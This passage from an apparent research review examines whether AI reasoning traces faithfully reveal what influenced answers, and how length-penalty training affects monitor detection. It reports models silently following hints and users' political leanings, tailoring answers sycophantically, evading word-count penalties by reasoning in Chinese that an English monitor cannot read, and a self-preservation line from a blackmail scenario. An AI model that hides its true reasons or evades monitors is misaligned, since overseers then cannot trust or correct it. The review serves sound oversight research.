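When a trace never mentions the hint, the hint's influence may be spread across too many sentences for pruning to isolate. Macar and colleagues took 40 such traces, each ending in the wrong answer that the hint suggested. They removed the hint from the prompt and gave the model longer and longer openings from each trace. The chance of the hinted answer usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. The word "Wait" also appeared 30% less often in traces written with a hint. An auditor comparing full traces might notice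 this reduced self-doubt, but pruning tends to remove expressions of doubt from every trace.

Pruning the self-preservation sentences would also give a more accurate picture of what drove the decision. Someone who reads "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" may conclude that this motive caused the blackmail, but the resampling results don't support that conclusion. The sentence would still be useful to someone monitoring for dangerous attitudes, because a sentence can be informative about a model without causing its output.

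Zhai et al., Yu et al. and Nikankin et al. all decide which steps to keep by whether they lead to the correct answer, so their methods don't apply directly to traces that end in a wrong answer. The True-Thinking Score doesn't have this limitation because it uses the model's own answer.

Readers also cannot easily check whether the right steps were removed. When Nikankin and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge from the text which steps were removable, it was right at most 60% of the time. An auditor who has the original trace could instead mark the steps with large effects, which would draw attention to them without hiding the rest.

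## Whether full-length traces reveal influences and predict behaviour

Models often leave hints out of full-length traces, so shortening may not be the reason a shortened trace omits one. Judging the effect of shortening therefore requires knowing how often full-length traces mention the things that changed an answer, and how well they help readers predict the model's behaviour on other inputs.

### Planting a hint

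In a hint test, a researcher asks a model a question, records the answer, and asks again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the researcher checks whether its trace mentions the hint. The researcher discards cases where the answer stays the same, because the hint may have had no effect.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they biased their prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority, and these biases changed the models' answers without appearing in the traces. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* takes this as evidence against the idea that the question affects the answer only through the trace, which is a narrower conclusion than that the trace played no part.

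Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. By Young's account, they used six types of hint on multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. When reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, they still mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

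Young repeated the test with 498 questions on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Young then judged the traces with two automatic methods. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether each trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. The second accepted any trace containing certain keywords, such as "professor", and sent the rest to a panel of three models. The table leaves out the sixth hint, which moved the suggested answer to the first position and rarely changed anything.

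| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, Sonnet (%) | Acknowledged, keywords and panel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Tags in the prompt list this as the answer key | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4 | 88.4 |

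The professor's row shows that the admission rate depends heavily on how an admission is defined. Nearly all of these traces counted as admissions under the method that accepts a bare mention, but Sonnet classified only about half as relying on the professor's opinion. A trace that mentions the professor and then argues for the answer on other grounds would count only under the first method.

With Sonnet as the judge, the overall disclosure rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the figure Chen, Benton and colleagues reported. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a different judging standard and possible updates to the model explain the gap. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model. The test also infers influence from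 one pair of runs, so a model whose answers vary between runs could have switched to the hinted answer by chance.

Whether a model acknowledges an influence also depends on the kind of influence. Young cites work by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Omissions can also be found without hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in models' answers to standard questions. If a model answers yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the question is reversed, at least one of its two arguments must be wrong, even if each looks sensible alone. Reasoning models did better on such tests but still weren't entirely faithful.

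### Omitted hints that still act through the trace

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests wrongly count incomplete traces as unfaithful, since leaving something out doesn't make the rest of the trace false.

In tests of three small models, at least 80% of the traces behind hinted answers did not mention the hint. A different test, applied to some of these traces, trained the model to forget one reasoning step at a time and checked whether its answer changed. For one model, at least half of the traces that could be tested contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. This is a lenient standard, since one such step is enough for the whole trace to count as faithful.

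In another experiment, they sampled many traces per question and measured how often at least one in a group of 16 mentioned the hint. With the professor hint, this happened close to 90% of the time for one model. They take this as evidence that the models can report the hint but often don't have room to. But an auditor usually has only one trace, and if each trace independently had just a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the rate for groups of 16 would still be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. For hints hidden in tags or marked with black squares, extra samples made little difference.

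Their most useful result for an auditor is that some of a hint's effect on the answer passed through traces that never mentioned the hint. They measured this with causal mediation analysis, which separates the effect that passes through the trace from the effect that goes directly from the prompt to the answer. For example, if the hint is a professor's opinion, the model might look harder for evidence that supports it. The resulting argument in the trace would contribute to the answer without revealing why the model made it.

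### Preferences in emails and notes

An AI assistant that reads someone's email can pick up preferences the person never stated in the request. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on this in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, a cue reveals whether the user is liberal or conservative. The researchers put the cue either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as an email search. In some cases they stated the user's leaning outright, and in others they left the model to infer it from raw messages.

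They required more than a mention. The trace had to record a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. Their main measure is the share of all cued cases in which the answer follows the preference without such a record:

silent adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those with a recorded decision)

If half the answers follow the preference and 60% of those have a recorded decision, silent adoption is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

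All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when the same wording came from a user. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference. Silent adoption was 3 to 21 points higher for tool output than for user messages. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed this gap for seven of them, but in four of those seven, it narrowed mainly because silent adoption rose for user messages.

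These figures may overstate how much influence went unreported. Across the four conditions, 43% to 58% of answers followed the preference, and a model that ignored the cue and picked one of the two sides at random would match it half the time. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by using only cases where the model took no firm position without a cue. Some answers could still have matched the preference by chance, and in those cases there was no influence for the trace to report.

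They also asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect tailored answers. Its score was the probability that it rated a random tailored case as more suspicious than a random untailored one, so guessing scores 0.5. Given the prompt, answer and trace, it scored between 0.71 and 0.73. Compared with the prompt and answer alone, the trace added only 0.01 to 0.02 for cues in user messages and no detectable amount for cues from tools. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained at least 0.02 from the trace in every condition.

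Asking a model to hide an influence may make the influence easier to detect. Gema and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Duzan and Cooper Stickland in which a monitor detected 60% to 94% of changes in behaviour when the prompt told the model to act on a cue and conceal it. When the same cue appeared as a casual aside, detection fell by 41 to 46 percentage points in two of the four settings. Concealment requires planning, which the model can write out in its trace, whereas an aside can shift an answer without any plan.

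### Predicting the next answer

Hint tests check for one omission that the researcher planned. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on similar inputs. If a model says that a patient's age led it to diagnose heart disease, the observer should expect a different answer for a similar but much younger patient.

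The observer, another language model, sees the original question and answer and predicts the answer to a related question. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it. Normalized simulatability gain is the improvement as a share of the largest possible improvement:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation eliminates 9 of every 30 errors, a gain of 0.09/0.30 = 0.30. A negative gain means that the observer makes more errors with explanations than without them.

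Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, income, moral dilemmas and similar subjects. The questions in each pair differed in at most two features and, except for the moral dilemmas, came from real records. Every model's explanations helped observers predict its behaviour, with gains between 0.11 and 0.37. Most of the explanations were written for users, but the conclusions were the same when the observers read reasoning traces instead.

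The benefit varied by subject, from 0.06 on moral dilemmas to 0.43 on diabetes. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five observer models made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

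An explanation could help the observer simply by giving good reasons for the answer, whether or not the model used them. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 0.359 to 0.317 for GPT-5 models and from 0.350 to 0.332 for Gemma 3 models. They take the drop as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But explanations from outside models, which had no access to the original computation, still provided about nine tenths of the gain, so much of the predictive value comes from reasons that any capable model could have written.

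The score also depends on how predictable the model is without the explanation. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained a model to behave more consistently with its stated rules, and an observer's accuracy without those rules rose from 73.0% to 78.5%, which lowered the gain. In the earlier example, if accuracy without the explanation rose to 75% and accuracy with it stayed at 79%, the gain would fall from 0.30 to 0.16. The observer can also cause a low score. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can bypass the explanations they are given. The same paper cites findings by Hong and Roth that a model's written reasoning helps observers more than a list of the input features that mattered.

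### OpenAI's suite and the g-mean-squared score

The suite that Guan and colleagues built covers a wider range of behaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations of three types:

- Intervention tests change something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell why the behaviour changed.
- Process tests use problems with few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires particular theorems, and check whether the monitor can tell which steps the model took.
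- Outcome-property tests check whether the monitor can predict a measurable property of the output, such as whether a program cheats.

The suite uses the score described earlier, so a monitor that catches 90% of positive cases and clears 80% of negative ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Guan and colleagues call the score g-mean-squared because it is the square of the two shares' geometric mean. It treats both errors alike, so a monitor that misses half the cheating and rarely raises a false alarm can score the same as one that catches nearly all the cheating and flags half the innocent cases.

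OpenAI found that monitors did much better with the trace than with only actions and answers in almost every setting. Monitorability was generally good, but it was very low in a test of sycophancy, where a model bends its judgment to please the user. Reinforcement learning did not appear to reduce monitorability much, though this finding comes from two training runs.

Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor, but other results suggest that length itself isn't the cause. Young found no consistent relation between trace length and disclosure across models. Gema and colleagues found that more reasoning effort reduced silent adoption in both GPT-OSS models but not consistently in DeepSeek V4 Pro or Inkling. A longer trace also gives an automatic judge more text in which to find an admission. None of these comparisons involves length pressure, which changes what training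 rewards.

OpenAI also examined model size by training a family of models with different amounts of computing power. A larger model does more computation for each token it generates, so more of its reasoning can happen without appearing in the trace. A developer could replace a large model at low reasoning effort with a smaller one at high effort and get similar ability and better monitorability, but this would use more computing time. OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax". It trained each model only once, and one was far from the trend.

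Monitors also did better when researchers asked the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint, and let the monitor read the reasoning that came before the reply. Showing the monitor only the reply helped less. An auditor can use follow-up questions to recover some of the information missing from a trace, at least while the model is still available.

### Listing every factor

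A model can pass a hint test even if its reasoning trace omits other factors that affected its answer. For example, a loan model's trace might include that it followed the bank manager's suggestion but omit the applicant's debts, which also affected the decision. A reader couldn't reconstruct the decision from that trace. Meek and colleagues (2025) therefore combine faithfulness with verbosity, which measures whether the trace lists every factor needed to solve the task. According to Young, they found that models can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because they omit key factors, and that results varied sharply between model families.

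A short trace can score well on verbosity in this sense, because the measure isn't a word count. The measure is close to the coverage score of Emmons and colleagues, who found that several leading models did well on their measures of ordinary traces. They recommend separate tests for models that deliberately try to evade a monitor. The list can also omit a factor because nobody thought to look for it, which is harder to rule out in a real loan decision than in a mathematics problem.

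### Tasks that a model can't do without a trace

In most of these tests, a model can use the hint without working anything out. The essay *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests asking why a trace mentions anything. Training for correct answers rewards a model for writing down intermediate results that it can't compute in a single pass through its layers, but not for repeating a hint that is already in the prompt.

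Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) build on this point in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. If harmful behaviour takes several dependent steps, the model has to work through them in its trace, which gives a monitor something to read. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) precisely define the limit on reasoning outside the trace as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps. They calculated upper bounds on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models. A model that can carry unreadable memory from step to step has a higher depth, and according to *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), such models are likely to be much harder to monitor.

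METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested the argument in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It gave models mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. The problems had whole-number answers and were not multiple choice, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. Some clues stated the answer, while others required the model to do a calculation or solve a puzzle to find it.

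METR counted a trace as faithful if it either mentioned the clue or showed every major step in working it out. If the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a trace that attributes the numbers to a dream but multiplies 8 by 2 and adds 7 still counts as faithful. Among 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without a trace, METR found only three whose traces were plausibly unfaithful. The models did not reliably meet the stricter standard of disclosing the clue, even when the clues were complex.

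A second model then tried to tell from the trace whether a clue had been used. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs with clues and 96.2% of those without, a g-mean-squared of about 0.96. It did almost as well on clues that needed no working out. The design probably made detection easier, because the models couldn't solve these problems without the clues and their traces would often lack a real derivation. A biased judgment about a loan or a patient doesn't leave that gap in the trace. False alarms would also matter in practice. If 1% of 10,000 runs used a clue, the detector would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 376 others.

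The argument concerns the difficulty of the clue, which METR varied. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found that harder tasks were less monitorable, which seems to contradict the argument. But its tests mostly added hints to questions, and a harder question didn't necessarily make the hint harder to use.

Critics reply that a trace can be necessary without being an explanation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites Levy and colleagues, who suggest treating the trace as an "externalized computational state", more like a machine's working memory than a message to a reader. METR concedes that if a model needs the trace, the information must be in it somewhere, but a reader may not be able to understand it. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers using chains of thought nonetheless treat them as a way to interpret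 the model. Among medical papers, the share was 38%.

The argument also doesn't cover influences that don't require reasoning steps. Flattery, a stereotype or a preference mentioned in an email can change an answer in a single pass, and the disclosure rates above are often low for these influences.

### Different computations behind the same text

Xiong and colleagues also examined the internals of the models they trained. As g-mean-squared rose, the models attended more to the prompt, and their answers often attended less to the trace. The researchers attribute the improvement mainly to that shift and to more uniform outputs, rather than to a stronger dependence on the written reasoning. A trace can therefore become more useful to a monitor without the answer depending on it more.

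Two models could write identical text in response to every prompt but compute their answers differently. One might work out that 9 apples are left while it reads the question, then write the subtraction and the addition. The other might write the same two lines and get 9 from them. A hint test could show that both models leave out a professor's guess, and a prediction test could measure how well their traces help an observer predict their next answers. Each test would give the two models the same score. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to alter the trace partway through or measure the activations inside each model.

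## Training models to reason in fewer tokens

Training a model to reason in fewer tokens changes what it learns to write, so there is no fuller version for an auditor to consult, as there is for a pruned trace. Developers usually encourage shorter traces through the reward in reinforcement learning. These rewards differ in which traces they shorten and when they stop shortening them.

### Limits, targets and rankings

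The simplest reward has no term for length. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, set a limit of L tokens and discard everything the model writes beyond it:

reward = 1 if the first L tokens contain a correct final answer, and 0 otherwise

Under a limit of 4,000 tokens, a correct answer gets the same reward at token 400 as at token 3,900, and no reward at token 4,100. The limit therefore gives no incentive to shorten attempts that already fit. Hou and colleagues got their best results with small models by lowering the limit in rounds, from 4,000 to 3,000 to 2,000 tokens. On four mathematics benchmarks, this cut the average output of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 10,355 tokens to 3,574, while accuracy went from 56.8% to 57.4%. The larger QwQ-32B's output fell by about half, and its accuracy dropped from 85.6% to 82.4%.

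In one problem, the model must find the fewest miles Suzanne can walk in February if she walks four miles every third day. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, the original model used 453 tokens on understanding the question, reached the limit and answered 40, the total if she starts on the 1st. The retrained model used 166 tokens on this, tried starting on the 2nd and got the right answer, 36. Its trace still shows the first attempt and the correction. Across many problems, though, words of hesitation such as "Wait" became much rarer after training, while words that accompany calculation became slightly more frequent.

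Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, instead put a target in the prompt, such as "Think for 1,000 tokens", and penalise any departure from it:

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not) − α × |target − actual length|

With α = 0.0003, missing the target by 1,000 tokens in either direction lowers the reward by 0.3. Training uses random targets between 100 and 4,000 tokens so that users can later choose a length. Self-correction phrases were about half as frequent in 512-token outputs as in 4,096-token ones, even after adjusting for length. The same target-length penalty lowered accuracy in the comparison by Massoli and colleagues, including a drop of 13.8 points for one small model on a set of competition problems.

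A third reward compares the model with itself. The Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, found that traces grew much longer during reinforcement learning, and added a reward for being shorter than the other attempts at the same problem:

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A correct attempt receives λ, and a wrong one receives λ only if λ is negative. If the attempts range from 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, a correct attempt gets +0.5 at 1,000 tokens, 0 at 2,000 and −0.5 at 3,000. A wrong attempt gets 0 at 1,000 tokens and −0.5 at 3,000, so training never rewards a wrong answer for being short. Training multiplies this amount by a weight and adds it to the reward for correctness. This group length penalty compares attempts with one another, so unless they all have the same length, it keeps favoring shorter traces however short they have become.

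### Nine trained models in fifteen settings

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues compared the three rewards in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They trained three open models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B) on 2,223 competition mathematics problems, once with each reward, which produced nine trained models. They ran the L1 models at budgets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, making 15 settings in total.

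To measure faithfulness, they used the seven prediction tasks of Mayne and colleagues. In six, the model reads a description of a person and predicts whether an employee will leave, a customer will accept a bank's offer, breast cancer will return, a patient has heart disease or diabetes, or someone has a high income. In the seventh, it decides which group of people a self-driving car should spare. The score is again simulatability gain, which measures how much a trace improves an observer's predictions about related cases. Three other language models served as observers.

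The table gives the simulatability gain and, after the slash, the model's consistency, both in per cent. Consistency is the share of ten repeated answers to a question that match the model's most common answer.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 29.8 / 90.9 | 32.7 / 89.1 | 38.4 / 91.9 |
| ThinkPrune | 29.6 / 91.3 | 29.0 / 87.9 | 38.5 / 91.5 |
| Group length penalty | 33.1 / 90.9 | 23.0 / 84.9 | 29.7 / 88.8 |
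| L1, 512 tokens | 30.6 / 89.4 | 24.6 / 88.0 | 21.5 / 84.7 |
| L1, 1,000 tokens | 26.4 / 89.3 | 24.3 / 87.1 | 21.3 / 84.4 |
| L1, 3,000 tokens | 25.3 / 87.8 | 26.4 / 86.2 | 20.3 / 83.2 |

The gain fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. Olmo3-7B with L1 had the largest losses. Its traces shrank by about 70%, and the gain fell from 38.4% to about 21%. Before training, observers predicted the model's answers correctly 64.2% of the time without the trace and 77.9% with it. After training, at the 1,000-token budget, they were correct 65.0% of the time without the trace and 72.4% with it.

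Some models' traces became much shorter without losing predictive value. ThinkPrune shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 42% and Olmo3-7B's by 29% without reducing the gain. The group length penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 65%, and the gain rose from 29.8% to 33.1%, though the margins of error overlap. But the same penalty shortened Qwen3-4B's traces by 75% and lowered the gain from 32.7% to 23.0%.

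Length alone doesn't explain the pattern. With the group length penalty, Qwen3-8B wrote traces of about 350 tokens. Olmo3-7B, running L1 at its largest budget, wrote traces nearly three times as long and lost 18 points.

### Less consistent answers

Across the 15 settings, the change in simulatability gain correlated at 0.87 with the change in consistency but only at 0.46 with the change in trace length. This is because an inconsistent model is hard to predict. If a model answers "yes" to a question 60% of the time, an observer can at best guess "yes" every time and be right 60% of the time, whatever the trace contains.

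Lewis-Lim and colleagues calculated this ceiling for each model by scoring an ideal observer that always guesses the most common answer. The highest attainable gain was between 64% and 73% for the base models, and 47% for Olmo3-7B with L1 at the largest budget. By their estimate, the lower ceiling accounted for more than half of the loss in 8 of the 11 settings where the gain fell. For Qwen3-4B with L1 at the two smaller budgets, however, it accounted for only about a quarter of the loss, so the traces themselves must have become less useful to observers.

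The correlation of 0.87 between consistency and the score is partly arithmetic, because consistency limits the score by construction. The 15 points also come from only nine trained models. The estimates for each setting are better evidence, because they distinguish between information that no trace could have given an observer and information that this trace left out.

It is also debatable whether a loss of consistency is a loss of faithfulness. A trace could accurately describe how the model reached one answer, even if the model would have reasoned and answered differently on another attempt. That trace is faithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition. But the score measures how well a trace predicts what the model will do with the next patient or loan applicant, and this trace predicts that poorly.

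The diabetes task shows how this can happen. Before L1 training, Olmo3-7B answered "yes" for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and "no" for 99% of the others. The deciding factor given in its traces was glucose, so an observer who believed them could predict almost every answer. After training, at the 1,000-token budget, the model answered "yes" in 91% of attempts for patients with diabetic glucose levels, about half for those with prediabetic levels and a quarter for those with normal levels. Consistency fell from 99.4% to 83.5%, and the simulatability gain from 76.7% to 11.8%.

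The trained model's traces still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor. An auditor who read a few of them would have found a shorter version of the same explanation and no sign that the answers no longer followed it reliably. Someone would have to run the model several times on the same patient to find out. This check takes little compute and detects the failure that caused most of the losses in this experiment.

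Training made some answers more consistent. On the bank task, L1 raised Qwen3-4B's consistency from 74.7% to 83–85%, and the gain rose by about 20 points. On the breast cancer task, Qwen3-8B's consistency rose from 84.2% to 90–95%, and the gain rose by 10 to 19 points. The mathematical training data had nothing to do with banks or cancer, so it would have been hard to predict which tasks would improve.

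### Cases where the answer changes

The base models' traces lowered observers' accuracy by 2 to 3 points on related cases whose answer differed from the original answer. An ideal observer would have gained 6 to 10 points. This weakness doesn't show up in averages over all the related cases. After training, the traces lowered observers' accuracy by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings.

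In one example, the base Olmo3-7B was given descriptions of two patients that differed only in genetic risk of diabetes. It answered "no" for the first patient, whose genetic risk was low, and "yes" for the second, whose risk was medium. Its trace for the first patient discussed genetic risk but gave glucose as the deciding factor. All three observers who read that trace wrongly predicted "no" for the second patient, while all three who had not read it correctly predicted "yes". A trace can name the factor that matters most and still mislead readers about which factor would have changed the decision, which auditors often need to know to judge whether the decision was fair.

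### How much of the damage comes from length pressure

Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared each trained model with its base model. They didn't train a model on the same problems without length pressure, so some of the changes could come from the extra training itself.

L1 also reduced accuracy more than the other rewards did. On the MATH-500 benchmark, ThinkPrune and the group length penalty left all three models within two points of their original accuracy, or above it. At the 512-token budget, L1 lowered Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B from 92% to 68%, and Qwen3-4B from 89% to 69%. Olmo3-7B barely adjusted its length to the target. It averaged 1,231, 1,292 and 1,422 tokens when asked for 512, 1,000 and 3,000, and its accuracy was poor at all three targets. Olmo3-7B also had the largest loss of simulatability, which may simply be the result of a training run that went badly.

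Yet lower accuracy doesn't fully explain the drops in simulatability gain. Qwen3-8B with L1 at 512 tokens kept its full gain despite being 24 points worse at mathematics. At 3,000 tokens, it was only five points worse, but its gain fell by 4.6 points.

### Detecting flattery and misleading medical cues

The monitoring tests were narrower and measured whether another model can tell from the trace when something in the prompt has changed the answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested two influences. The first was sycophancy, which they tested with the preference cues of Gema and colleagues. For the second, they added a sentence to each of 150 medical exam questions, saying either that most colleagues believe a certain wrong answer or that doctors most often choose it.

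The monitor was scored with g-mean-squared, adjusted because a model may give the suggested answer even without the cue. If the model gives that answer 80% of the time with the cue and 40% of the time without it, the cue accounts for at least half of the suggested answers given with the cue. A monitor then gets full credit for detection if it flags half of those answers. This adjustment avoids penalizing a trace for omitting an influence that wasn't there, but it can also give full credit to a monitor that flags the wrong half.

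Sycophancy remained visible in the shortened traces. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its base model, even with traces up to 70% shorter. The shortest traces still summarised the user's profile first and then connected it to the answer, as in "Since Greg is left leaning, he might emphasize the negative aspects". Training also did not make the models more sycophantic. The effect of the user's preferences on their answers stayed within 0.03 of the base model's in 22 of 26 comparisons and fell in the other four.

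With the medical cues, most trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less. The exception was L1 at the 512-token budget, which lowered the score by more than 0.2 on all three models, including from 0.87 to 0.62 on Qwen3-4B. The cues also influenced some models' answers more after training. Adding the sentence about what doctors most often choose raised the probability of the suggested answer by 0.25 for the base Olmo3-7B and by 0.39 for the same model trained with the group length penalty.

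The cue's influence was hidden in two ways. One was that some traces didn't mention the cue at all. With Qwen3-8B, the monitor judged that the model had ignored the cue in 6% of cued answers before training and 40% after L1 training at the smallest budget. One question described a teenager who developed rigid muscles and a fever after surgery. The correct answer was dantrolene, but the prompt included a cue that doctors most often choose cyproheptadine. Both versions of the model chose cyproheptadine. The base model gave the cue as its reason, while the trained model gave clinical reasons for the drug and never mentioned the cue.

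In other traces, the cue still appeared, but as confirmation of a conclusion the model seemed to have reached independently. One trace reads "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect". On Qwen3-4B, the share of such cases rose from 11% to 37%. Following its instructions, the monitor counted them as failures to disclose. Someone searching for "colleagues" would have found the cue and might have noticed that it matched the model's answer, but would have had no reason to think it decisive.

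### Relative and absolute compression

Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that the loss of monitorability correlated (0.68) with how much training had shortened the traces relative to the base model's. The results don't fit well with the explanation that very short traces have no room for the cue. Olmo3-7B with L1 at the 512-token budget wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B did with ThinkPrune, yet it scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83.

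If this is right, an auditor can't judge a trace by its length alone. A 400-token trace may be normal for one model and heavily compressed for another. The auditor would also need the base model's average trace length on the same kind of question, which outsiders may not have.

The evidence favoring relative length over absolute length is weak. Both measures rank the trained versions of any one base model in the same order, so they can be separated only by comparing the three base models, which may differ in other ways. The way training shortens traces may also matter. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the group length penalty shortened Qwen3-4B's traces by 78% and L1 at its smallest budget by 82%, but only L1 produced a drop of more than 0.2 on the medical cues.

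### Why other experiments disagree

*Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, it predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability, and confirmed this in toy tasks with a penalty on every trace longer than a fixed threshold. They also report that *Reasoning Under Pressure* (MacDermott, Wei and colleagues, 2025) penalised the number of words and found no consistent effect on monitorability. Some of the models in that study avoided the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. This probably worked because Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a simple word count is very low. Such a trace is short only by that count, and a monitor that reads only English couldn't understand it.

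A hint test gave the most optimistic result. It used the reward of Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, which reduces the credit for long correct answers:

reward = (1 if correct, 0 if not) × (1 − α × σ(z))

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the attempt is longer than the average correct attempt at the same problem, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. At α = 0.4, a correct answer of average length gets a reward of 0.8, and one that is a standard deviation shorter gets about 0.89. A wrong answer gets 0 regardless of its length.

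Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model were trained on mathematics with this reward, then tested on 5,000 general-knowledge questions with hints. Training made the models more likely to give a hint as a reason when it had changed their answer, and stronger penalties led to more disclosure. Even before training, the models tended to disclose hints more often in shorter traces. In the most compressed version of Qwen3-4B, that tendency explained only about 41% of the increase, and there is no good explanation for the rest.

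These results disagree largely because they measure disclosure differently. On Arora and Zanette's trained models, a search for keywords such as "professor" can show disclosure falling as the penalty grows, while a judge that checks for stated reliance on the hint finds it rising. A shorter trace has fewer chances to mention the professor in passing, but this is little evidence of whether it admits to following the professor. Keyword counts also vary considerably with the hint's position in the prompt.

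The task matters because some disclosures are much longer than others. Admitting that a user's politics shaped an answer takes one sentence, which fits easily in a 350-token trace. Explaining how six clinical measurements combined into a diagnosis takes far more. A researcher can also design a toy task in which the length penalty discourages the very text that a monitor needs. Harm in such a task shows that shortening traces can conflict with monitoring, though the sycophancy results show that it need not.

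The strength of compression also matters. Lewis-Lim and colleagues saw large losses on the medical cues only at the smallest budget, so an experiment with mild compression might have missed them. But the hint test showed no loss even when Qwen3-4B's output was cut to about 15% of the original, so compression strength can't be the full explanation either.

The models from the hint test also took shortcuts. When a text of about 2,500 tokens contained one misspelled word, the original Qwen3-4B went through it word by word and counted the errors correctly 94% of the time. After training, it sometimes checked whole paragraphs at once, and its accuracy fell to 84%. When asked to return a complete rewritten program, the most compressed version often left out parts that needed no changes, and another model that read its traces could not detect the omission. So the training that improved how the models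 disclosed hints also produced a habit that wasn't visible in the traces.

### Two predictions about compression

The form of the conditional bottleneck reward suggested two risks for oversight. Explanations could deteriorate unnoticed, and models could learn to leave out hints that influenced them. None of the experiments above used that reward, so they give only indirect evidence about these risks. But the rewards they did use also give no credit for explanation, and all except the hard limit can penalise a sentence about a hint for its length, like any other sentence.

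The results partly support the first prediction. In the diabetes task, the traces kept citing glucose after the answers stopped following it, and none of the rewards encouraged consistency between the two. Observers also did worse on cases where the answer changed. However, the prediction was that the traces would get worse, and most of the measured loss came from less consistent answers. The prediction was most worrying for wrong answers, but Lewis-Lim and colleagues don't report scores for those separately.

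The second prediction held only under the heaviest compression. With L1 at the smallest budget, references to the medical cue disappeared from many traces. Under milder compression they mostly remained, and the summaries of users' profiles remained throughout, although they only repeat the prompt. The penalty for such a sentence is tiny. With L1, 20 extra tokens lower the reward by 0.006, or raise it if the trace is below its target length.

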